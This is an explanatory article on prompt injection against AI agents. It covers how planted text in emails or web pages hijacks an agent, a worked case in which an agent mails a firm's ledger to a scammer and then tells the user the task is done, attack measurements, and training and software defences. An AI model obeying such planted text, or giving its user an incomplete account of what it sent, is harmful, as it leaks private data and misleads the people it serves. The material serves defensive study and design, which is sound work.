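# Prompt injection and visible trust boundaries: separating instructions from data, and showing the user which is which

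## How text from outside comes to command a language model

A large language model continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers build assistants on such models by describing the assistant's job in plain language and putting that description before whatever the user types. This design makes assistants vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text from a source with no authority to instruct it, such as a web page or an email.

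When assistants could only chat, prompt injection usually led to an embarrassing reply. Many assistants are now *agents*, language models connected to tools so that they can act as well as write. An agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests for software to do something, such as send an email or open a web page.

Suppose the bookkeeper at a small firm types one request to an AI agent. She asks it to total the amounts in this week's supplier mail and send the totals to the firm's auditor, whom she names.

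### One row of tokens

The application assembles the model's input before the model replies. It starts with the system text, in which the developer describes the assistant's job, its limits and its tools (search the mailbox, open a file, send a mail). Then it adds the bookkeeper's request. The model responds with a tool call for this week's supplier mail, ordinary software runs the search, and the application appends the resulting mails, word for word, to the same input. The model then runs again on the entire input. Files, web pages and notes stored from earlier sessions enter the same way. Software splits all of this text into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and the model receives a single long sequence of numbers.

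From that row the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The expression does not indicate who wrote $x_{40}$. The bookkeeper's request and a supplier's email both appear to the right of the bar as ordinary tokens.

Developers label each part of a model's input with a *role tag*, which shows whose text follows, such as system, user or tool. Careful developers also make sure that outside text cannot contain a working copy of a tag, so its writer cannot forge one. But the tag is only a few more tokens in the input. It changes the probabilities of the model's outputs because training has taught the model to treat text under different tags differently, and it does not block instructions in outside text. Models also judge a passage's role partly by its style, according to research that the programmer Simon Willison reports.

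### Instructions, data and the line between them

An *instruction* is text the system should act on, while *data* is text it should only read, summarise or reason about. Grammar does not determine which is which. "Please pay within thirty days" is an imperative, but in a supplier's invoice it is data. The assistant may report the payment term but should not pay the invoice.

Whether the model should follow instructions in a text depends on how the text arrived. A *channel* is a route by which text reaches the model, such as the user's typing, a file, a web page, a tool's output or stored memory. A channel has *authority* if the designer intends the model to follow instructions that arrive through it. In the accounts office, the system text and the bookkeeper's typing have authority, and the mailbox has none. The *trust boundary* separates channels that have authority from those that do not.

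Prompt injection here means text that a model follows as an instruction even though its source has no authority. It is *direct* if someone types it into the conversation and *indirect* if it arrives in material the model reads. In an early direct case, strangers tweeted new instructions at a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up had released in September 2022 to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work. One of them got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

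A lie in the data is different from an injected instruction. If a supplier inflates an invoice and the assistant includes the inflated figure in a total, the assistant has done its job on bad data. A trust boundary does not protect against this.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, at least on the stricter usage. Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted text with untrusted text. A jailbreaker is usually a user who wants something the model's maker has forbidden, while an indirect injection turns the assistant against its own user. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two terms, and the confusion comes partly from standard references. Pillar Security's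 *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, on the ground that both work through crafted input. The narrow usage is more useful for interface designers, since showing users the boundary between trusted and untrusted text does not stop a user who is the attacker.

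The company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its own *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The name "prompt injection" caught on that September with Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, written a day after Riley Goodside posted some examples. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence containing an instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again when the request included a long warning that the text might contain such tricks.

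In those examples the attacker was also the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the conversation could plant text where an assistant was likely to retrieve it. They named this indirect prompt injection. Their targets included the sidebar of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the browser. Text on that page, even text the user could not see, affected the model.

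### The ledger goes to the wrong address

Suppose one of this week's supplier emails is from a scammer. It contains a plausible invoice, followed by a paragraph disguised as a note about the audit. According to the note, the auditor now needs the complete ledger sent to an address that differs from the real one by one letter.

The search tool returns nine mails, and the application appends them all to the model's input, so the planted paragraph is now in the same token sequence as the bookkeeper's request. Sending figures to an auditor is already part of the task, so the paragraph looks like a detail of the job. The model produces three tool calls, which open the ledger, mail it to the address in the planted paragraph, and send the totals to the real auditor. The mail software runs its usual checks and finds that the call is well formed and that the account may send mail. The assistant then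 reports that it has totalled the invoices and sent the auditor the figures, so the task looks finished to the bookkeeper.

Every component except the model worked as intended, and nobody guessed a password. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails and a planted message leads it to find and share the user's bank statements.

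A model may well ignore the paragraph. Researchers measure the *attack success rate*, the share of injection attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The swindler needs only one success and can send a differently worded invoice every week.

### What the attacker has, and what the attacker lacks

The attacker in this report can get text to the model through a channel that has no authority to instruct it. Greshake and colleagues classify the ways to deliver this text. An attacker can put it on a public web page and wait for it to be retrieved, perhaps after raising the page's search ranking. Email is a more active method, because the attacker chooses the recipient. An attacker can also trick users into copying and pasting a snippet that contains the text, which is awkward because a stranger's words then arrive through the user's own channel. The planted text can be a short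 instruction to fetch a longer text from elsewhere.

The attacker cannot edit the system text or type as the bookkeeper. The attacker also cannot change the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or the software that carries out tool calls. An attacker who could change any of those would not need injection.

An attack succeeds when the agent does something the attacker wanted and the user did not ask for. In the accounts office, it succeeds if the agent sends the ledger to the wrong address.

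Harm on that scale needs both a confused model and the power to act. If the assistant could read mail and show totals but could not send anything, the worst result of the same confusion would be a strange or false paragraph for the bookkeeper to read. If it could send mail but did not mistake the note for an order, it would not send the ledger. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, say that a browser assistant that can only summarise is a low risk, while one that can send mail, run commands or make payments is a valuable target.

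Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a short test for whether a system is vulnerable to data theft. A system is vulnerable if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The accounts assistant meets all three conditions and needs them for its work. Willison says the test leaves out other, nastier harms that come through tools, such as deleted files.

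Even the low-risk summariser can do harm, though. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries among the threats, because a reader who trusts the assistant may act on them. They also describe injections that last or spread. Planted text can get into an assistant's stored memory and return in later sessions, and an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the text on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does.

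### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" borrows from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old and largely under control. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by gluing strings together:

```
query = "select total from invoices where supplier = '" + name + "'"
```

If the name is ordinary, the database looks up that supplier's totals. But someone can enter a name that contains a quotation mark, then a semicolon, then a command to delete the table. The quotation mark closes the value early, and the database reads the rest as a second command. Text that should have been data has become an instruction, as it did in the accounts office. In an August 2025 talk, Willison still said that gluing trusted and untrusted text together was the root cause of both problems.

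Databases have a cure for it:

```
query = "select total from invoices where supplier = ?"
run(query, [name])
```

This is a parameterised query. The database first works out the command, which is one lookup with one comparison, and treats the question mark as an empty slot. The name arrives afterwards, so it cannot change the command. If the name contains an order to delete the table, the database looks for a supplier with that name and finds none, without having to recognise the attack. Some database drivers get the same effect by escaping the dangerous characters.

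In 2022 Willison hoped for a way to call language models with the instruction in one parameter and the data in another. One of OpenAI's GPT-3 models already had separate fields for "instruction" and "input", but it still followed instructions planted in the input field. Goodside tried quoting the outside text in a strict format, but somebody soon got around this with text that appeared to close the quotation and start a new task. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his post that such a parameterised prompt looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models' current design.

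This is because a database parses its command before it fills in the value, while a model has no point at which its command is complete. In the formula above, each new token depends on everything in the row, so the last line of the ninth email can still change what the assistant takes its task to be.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. The known defences (training models to rank instructions above data, marking the data, detecting attacks) all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. The post therefore replaces the idea of code injection with an older one, the *confused deputy*, a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks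 into using its privileges for them. The accounts assistant is such a deputy because it uses the bookkeeper's right to send mail on behalf of whoever wrote the note. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Its owners can reduce the likelihood and harm of an attack without removing the risk.

This argument rests on how present models work, and the post's wording varies from "may never" to "can't be mitigated". A different architecture might have something like the question mark in the query. But companies with every reason to announce a cure have not claimed one. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from, and OpenAI compares it to phishing and other scams, which nobody expects to end.

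David C's post recommends assuming that an attacker who controls the text may come to control every tool the model can call, and putting the protection in ordinary software that limits what the system can do. It adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The history of SQL injection adds some urgency to this advice, since attacks first described in the 1990s peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases and few had dealt with the flaw.

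### Planted instructions on the open web

Until 2026 most evidence on indirect injection came from laboratories. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for it on real web pages. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, sites). They searched these for 3,963 telltale phrases and reviewed the 27,860 matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, to exclude tutorials and articles that only discuss the attack. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

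That is about eight pages in a million. Even this figure overstates how many people are involved, because a site owner can put one sentence on every page. In the wider collection, which adds results from two search engines for internet-facing machines, one template accounts for 1,463 pages on two hosts, and 54 templates cover 95 per cent of all instances. The added results came from searches for the phrases, so they help to describe the instructions but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

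The wider collection holds 15,387 instances, and some of them carry more than one label:

| Purpose | Instances | A typical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the output | 8,894 | Return a quantity of random numbers |
| Protect content from reuse | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Put a given word in the reply |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | Drop the task and do another |
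| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authority |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the hidden system text |

Most of this text comes from site owners trying to fend off or annoy the machines that read their pages. Attacks that empty a ledger hardly appear. About 87 per cent of the text is invisible to human visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions. They gave 13 models 100 of the instructions, each inside its page and in four formats, and asked for a summary of the page. By their counts, the models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was highest, at 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text. Some of the low rates for other formats are less reassuring, because long pages exceeded the models' input limits and produced no usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted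 instruction but still followed it. The test used one harmless task and crude, untargeted text, and gave the models no tools, so it doesn't show how a working agent would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

Google ran a similar search, also using Common Crawl, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers matched known phrases, had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each hit, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, search-engine manipulation, attempts to keep agents away, and a small number of mostly unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. They repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and saw a relative rise of 32 per cent in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

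That figure is widely cited but hard to interpret, because Google gives no absolute counts. The rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If the unit is the page, one operator with a large site could account for much of it. These gaps don't show that the rise is noise, but they make it weak evidence of a trend.

Both searches catch explicit wording that researchers already know, but miss paraphrases, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and it would miss planted text that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

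Security vendors report rarer but more serious cases from their own monitoring. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint found a web page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for AI agents that can make payments. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Both companies sell security products, and single cases cannot show how common such pages are.

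None of these counts covers private mail, which is the larger gap for the accounts office. The swindler already has the firm's address and can send the false invoice directly, whereas the author of a poisoned web page has to wait for an agent to visit it.

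## How far a model can be taught to keep instructions and data apart

The designer of the bookkeeper's assistant must first decide how much to rely on the model to maintain the trust boundary. If the model reliably treated supplier mail as data, it would not act on the swindler's paragraph under the invoice. Researchers have found several ways to make models more likely to do this, and most work well against attacks written in advance but less well against an attacker who can see what failed and try again.

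### Marking the outside text

The easiest methods to apply change only the model's input. *Spotlighting*, from 2024, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. In the simplest version, the application puts a delimiter before and after each supplier mail, and the system text includes an instruction to treat everything between the delimiters as material to read. Other versions mark the mail throughout by changing the text itself, for example by putting a rare symbol between all the words. *Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the input ends with the bookkeeper's own instruction.

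Neither method is strong enough to rely on now. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. With no defence, five kinds of prewritten attack succeeded against the small open model Qwen3-4B in 33 per cent of runs on average. Delimiters reduced this to 29 per cent and sandwiching to 17 per cent. Against an attack that imitates the markers of a chat format, delimiters made almost no difference (45.7 per cent compared with 46.2).

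Filters that scan outside text before the model reads it have a different weakness. In the same tests, a filter called PromptGuard stopped every plain order to ignore earlier instructions, but the agent still obeyed 31 per cent of the attacks that imitated the format of its tools. PromptGuard also discards the whole tool result when it flags something. Under the plain attacks, the agent finished the user's task in about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 46 per cent with no filter. In the accounts office, where one search returns nine emails, such a filter would discard eight genuine invoices along with the fake one.

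### Training the model to respect the boundary

Training can change how the model responds to a mark. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system text above user text and lets the model use tool results as information but not follow instructions in them. Developers write training examples in which texts of different rank conflict, and they reward the model for following the higher-ranked text.

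StruQ, from the same year, imitates the parameterised query. Ordinary software puts the request in one channel and the outside text in another, with reserved markers between them. The developers plant instructions in the data channel of many training examples and train the model to answer as it would have without them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a secure front end joined to a specially trained model. Only the front end resembles the question mark that serves as a placeholder in a database query. It guarantees that the emails arrive in the data channel, but whether the model ignores instructions there depends on training.

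SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers to poisoned examples. In each pair, one answer does the user's task and the other obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

In all these methods, a word still enters the model in the same form wherever it appears. A model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. ASIDE, a 2025 design by Zverev and colleagues, gives a token one embedding when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to the data. Every word of the ninth mail is then marked with its channel. A supplier cannot forge this mark by typing, because software assigns it, but the model still has to learn how to use the mark.

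A method from October 2026 tries to get a similar effect from only four embeddings. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, add four new tokens to a model's vocabulary, which mark the beginning and end of the instruction and the beginning and end of the data. (The name stands for "learnable trust-boundary delimiters".) They freeze the rest of the model and train only the embeddings of these tokens. They start from about 51,000 ordinary examples, leave half of them clean and plant instructions in the others. For a poisoned input $x$, let $y^+$ be the model's answer to the clean version and $y^-$ the answer it gives when the attack works. Training then minimises

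$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)]\big)$$

The first term rewards the right answer, much as StruQ's training does. The second rewards a gap between the right answer and the hijacked one, as in SecAlign. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much the gap counts.

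Zhao and colleagues tried this on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. On SEP, a benchmark with a different planted instruction for each example, the attack success rate fell from between 74 and 87 per cent to about 2 per cent. The position of the delimiters matters. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 34 per cent with four trainable tokens at the front of the input, but 3 per cent with the tokens at the boundaries.

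Older methods sometimes reached similar rates but reduced answer quality more. On the model Falcon3-7B, for example, the full version of StruQ cut the SEP rate from 78 to 2 per cent, but it also cut the share of answers that a judge model preferred to reference answers from 56 to 31 per cent. With the learned delimiters, that share was 57 per cent.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the delimiters and forges them, and the forgeries succeeded in less than half a per cent of cases. But the same five patterns of forgery were among the training examples, so the result shows that the model can resist attacks it was trained on. The benchmarks also use one instruction and one piece of text, with no tools. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) had similarly argued in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that the instruction hierarchy and SecAlign, which had held up against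 fixed attacks, could be judged properly only with automated attackers that learn.

### Measuring whose text the model takes it for

A model could resist a planted instruction in two ways. It might detect that the instruction came from a tool result, in which case the wording would not matter. Or it might have seen enough attacks in training to recognise this one, in which case a new wording could get through. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined the internals of several models to find out which happens in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026).

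Their instrument is a *role probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal numbers whose text the model is processing. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$, for every token $t$. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and converts the results into probabilities for the possible roles $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

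There are five roles: system, user, tool, the model's answer, and the model's own reasoning, which many models write out before they answer.

Training such a probe on ordinary conversations would not work, because tags and style go together there, so text in user tags also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of plain web text for each model and wrapped each passage in each of the five tags, making 1,250 sequences. Because the wording was identical across the five versions, the probe could only learn what the tags do to the hidden states. The researchers also added filler text so that position would not reveal the role. They accepted a probe only if it could also identify roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

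They then gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about growing tomatoes that included the model's own reasoning. The probe scored the reasoning text at 85 per cent as the model's own reasoning with the correct tags in place, and at 83 per cent with no tags. When user tags surrounded the whole conversation, all of it should have counted as the user's words, but the probe still scored the reasoning text at 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as the user's. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it was responding to the style of the text.

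For the accounts office, the more relevant test puts a user's words inside a tool result. Ye and colleagues ran 200 real conversations through gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even with tool tags around everything, text in a user's style scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text, and never more than 20 per cent as tool text. A model may therefore represent a planted paragraph that sounds like the bookkeeper much as it represents her own request.

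System text has a related weakness in gpt-oss-20b, where the score for system text depended mostly on how early the text came. Untagged words near the start of the input scored close to 100 per cent, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5 per cent. This matters for the instruction hierarchy because a model can rank system text first only if something in its internal state marks it as system text.

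### From confusion to a stolen file

The same researchers tested whether confusion leads to harm. They gave an agent access to a computer's command line and asked it to summarise a web page containing a hidden order to find a file of secrets and upload it. In a new attack, they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified the order. They tried both versions on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, with 100 pages each. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed. The order alone succeeded on 26 per cent of pages with gpt-oss-20b and on 0 to 2 per cent with the other five models. With the imitation reasoning added, the rate was 56 to 70 per cent on every model.

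The content of the imitation reasoning hardly mattered. In a parallel test in which a user typed forbidden requests, absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60 per cent against 63). Rewriting the text to keep its argument but remove its style cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates and placed the same upload order inside each. Some templates stated explicitly that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, they scored how strongly the order registered as user text and recorded whether the agent obeyed. The agent obeyed in 2 per cent of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70 per cent in the highest. In their regression, a score ten points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success even among templates that claimed the same source, so the claim to speak for the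 user doesn't fully explain the difference.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's hidden states) and that present defences rely on memorised attacks. The evidence supports the weaker claim that style and plain assertion affect the same internal signal as the tags and usually outweigh them. The tags do have some effect. In gpt-oss-20b, tool tags lowered the user score of user-style text from 99.7 to 87.6 per cent.

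The probe's five probabilities must add up to one, so it has to assign a role even to text that has none, and a score of 85 per cent on a conversation is not a measured degree of belief. The probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information when it acts. The link with success rates makes this use likely, but the researchers changed the text each time, and a change of wording may alter other things in the model. Changing the hidden state directly while leaving the text alone would be a stricter test.

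Measured by Ye and colleagues' probe, gpt-oss-120b is nearly as confused about roles as gpt-oss-20b. The probe gave user-style text in tool tags a user score of 85 per cent in the larger model and 88 per cent in the smaller one. But the larger model obeyed the ordinary planted order on at most 2 per cent of pages, compared with 26 per cent for the smaller one, so confusion does not always lead to obedience. Ye and colleagues would say that the larger model has learned to recognise orders to upload secret files. That fits with its failure to resist once they added the imitation reasoning, though a probe for roles cannot show whether a model has memorised an attack.

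The probes need access to a model's internal numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can run them on GPT-5 or o4-mini. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and used only one of them in the experiment with 1,000 attempts.

### The best case for training

Training that only teaches a model to resist known attacks should fail quickly against an attacker who keeps inventing new ones. To test this, He and colleagues ran such an attacker against models trained with their own method, PIPETTE, and with several earlier methods. The attacker was a small language model that wrote a planted instruction, saw what the agent did with it, and rewrote it. A second model scored how close the agent had come to obeying. The attacker had up to about 250 attempts at each of 40 AgentDojo tasks and stopped at the first success. One version of the attacker searched along branching paths,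 and another evolved new attacks from the best earlier ones. The rates below are the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Training against injection | Branching search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
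| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

Meta-SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign, and SecOPD trains a model to act as it would if the planted text were absent. Both helped, but Meta-SecAlign prevented only two of the genetic search's seven successes on Llama. The instruction hierarchy OpenAI trained into GPT-OSS-20B left 37 of 40 tasks open to a patient attacker, and PIPETTE reduced that number to four.

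PIPETTE trains the agent to check two things in its reasoning before each action: whether the latest tool result contains any instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. Outside text may supply details for such a goal but may not add a new one. In the accounts office, this should stop the agent from sending the ledger, since the bookkeeper never asked for it. The second check would help less if the note only replaced the auditor's address with a false one, because an address is the kind of detail that outside text may supply.

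The method also gives feedback on single words. During training, the developers know where the planted text is. For each token $y$ the agent produces, they compare its probability after a hint to ignore the planted text ($z^+$) with its probability after a hint to obey it ($z^-$), given the same input $H$:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid H, z^+)}{\pi(y \mid H, z^-)}$$

Training rewards tokens that fit the first hint better. This corrects the words that led the agent to go wrong, whereas a single score for the whole task would also penalise everything the agent did right. This matters because an agent can reach a low attack success rate by giving up whenever an email looks odd. In one comparison, standard training on poisoned examples cut the share of clean tasks that Llama-3.1-8B finished from 40 to 15 per cent, while with PIPETTE it finished 41 per cent.

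The agents that He and colleagues trained this way failed in less than half a per cent of AgentDojo runs on the two smallest models when the attacks were written in advance. These results are strong, but the attacker was a model of only four billion parameters, and its general prompts did not exploit anything about PIPETTE. A better attacker would probably succeed more often. But the test was harsh in one respect. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

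Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more patterns. This would be a good test for PIPETTE, whose checks might work without fixing the model's confusion about roles, because an agent can compare each action with the user's request even if it cannot tell who wrote an email.

Rates for commercial models need the same care. Ordinary injections succeeded against o4-mini and the GPT-5 models only 0 to 2 per cent of the time, but the test allowed one attempt per page, with no adaptation. One unfamiliar technique raised the rate above 50 per cent. OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about its tests, report almost no success for standard jailbreaks on these models, but imitation reasoning succeeded on 17 to 52 per cent of forbidden requests to the GPT-5 models and more than 80 per cent of those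 to o4-mini. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect later safety training to catch this trick. They also cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers reached success rates of 100 per cent against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. A designer who reads a low rate in a system card should find out how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could see the results and revise.

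### When more training attacks produce a weaker agent

Developers usually harden an agent by running an automated attacker against it and training the agent on every attack that works. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training on a larger collection of attacks can fail to make the agent safer.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, rewarding runs that finished the user's task without obeying the planted text. They attacked both copies in three new ways on the 40 AgentDojo tasks. In the worst of the three attacks, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5 per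 cent of tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three other set-ups, which used a different model, a different training method or both. But with 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, and the differences in these three set-ups were only one or two tasks each. The first result was a difference of 19 failures against 11, so the evidence that the larger collection produces a weaker agent comes mainly from that comparison.

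The proposed explanation is more convincing than the count. An automated attacker earns a reward for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it tends to use that trick everywhere. Both tools also reward variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's own paper reports that the tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little beyond that trick.

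To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They then measured how well the list explained attacks from a different source. For both tools, the score stopped improving early in the run. PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for a success that the current list cannot explain, and its score kept rising. It also produced the largest collection of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and the agents trained on those attacks were the most robust in all four set-ups. So a large collection does no harm in itself. But a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks is weak evidence of robustness unless the vendor also reports how many different strategies they contain.

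### One per cent, a hundred times

Suppose that training has brought the attack success rate down to 1 per cent per attempt, and that the swindler sends the firm one poisoned invoice a week. A hundred attempts take a little under two years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The firm is more likely than not to lose its ledger. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1 per cent, the designer would need each attempt to have only about a one in ten thousand chance of success.

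Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate the attacker's chance of success. For example, the 1 per cent average might come from an agent that always obeys the attacker on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Repeating the attack on a given task would then not help, and the chance of success after 100 attempts would still be 1 per cent. The results for GPT-OSS-20B with PIPETTE somewhat resemble this, since the genetic search succeeded on four tasks and failed on 36 others after about 250 attempts each.

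An attacker who learns from failed attempts pushes the figure the other way. The searches in He and colleagues' tests revise each attack based on earlier failures, so a later attempt can have a better chance than the first. The swindler gets less feedback, because the only sign of a failed attack is that no ledger arrives. But if the firm uses a commercial assistant, the swindler can buy access to the same one, practise on it and send only the wording that worked.

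A designer can therefore rely on training to make successful attacks rarer and harder, and should choose a well-trained model for that reason. But attacks can still succeed, as the NCSC warned, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce part of the boundary.

### Telling the model where a message came from

An agent might do better if the application told it more about each message, such as who sent it and what it was based on. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested this idea in October 2026 by having an agent prepare a short brief about an event or a resource with help from other agents. One of the other agents was dishonest and pressed for an action that the user had not approved, such as releasing the brief to outsiders. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B.

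Boots compared three versions of the same 80 encounters. In all three, the agent could see the sender's verified identity and a record of what the user had permitted. In the first version, it saw only these and requested an unauthorised action in 47.5 per cent of encounters. In the second, it also saw the reports each claim came from and their original sources, and the rate rose to 76.25 per cent. In the third, it received instructions to check the evidence and the limits of its permission. It also received the results of a software check on whether the records supported each claim, and the rate fell to 15 per cent.

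The rise in the second version is large (the 95 per cent interval runs from 16 to 40 percentage points), but the experiment does not show why it happened. A well-documented history may make a message look more official, and the agent may then treat a reason to believe the message as a reason to obey it. In these encounters the agents made none of the factual errors Boots was looking for. Every violation was a request for something the user had not allowed. Another of his experiments also supports this explanation. When the dishonest agent reminded the other of an earlier, limited agreement to cooperate, unauthorised requests rose from 43 to 97 per cent, although the agreement and the user's permission were the same in both conditions.

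Boots measured the 15 per cent failure rate with the instructions and the software check together and did not test them separately, so either might account for most of the effect. The failure rate was 27.5 per cent for the event briefs and 2.5 per cent for the resource briefs. Boots ran Qwen3-4B, a very small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might make better use of the ancestry.

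A label that records where a message came from does not specify what the sender may ask for. The agents in this study were given both facts and still confused them. In all three versions, a gate in ordinary software kept their unauthorised requests from taking effect by comparing each request with the user's actual permission.

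## Deciding which channels may give instructions

Before building a gate for the accounts assistant like the one in Boots's experiments, the designer has to decide which text can create a permission. The result is a list of channels, which the interface will later have to show the bookkeeper.

### Drawing up the list

The designer can work through four steps:

1. List every route by which text reaches the model.
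2. Name everyone who can write to each route.
3. Decide whether the route has authority.
4. State what its text may change: the goal of the task, a particular detail of it, or nothing.

The first step is easy to do badly because some routes don't look like places where anyone types. *SoK*, a survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), sorts attacks on agents by where they enter. These entry points include the prompt, retrieved documents, tools, cloud services, memory, other agents and the supply chain (the plug-ins and packages a developer installs). The survey also lists what an attacker needs for each, which helps with the second step. For example, an attacker must be able to change the documents in an index to poison it.

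More people can write to a channel than normally do. Every employee may be able to edit a file in a shared folder, and so can anyone who has taken over an employee's account. When the bookkeeper names the auditor, the assistant looks up the auditor's address in the address book. If the mail program adds senders to the address book automatically, the swindler can add an entry by sending an email.

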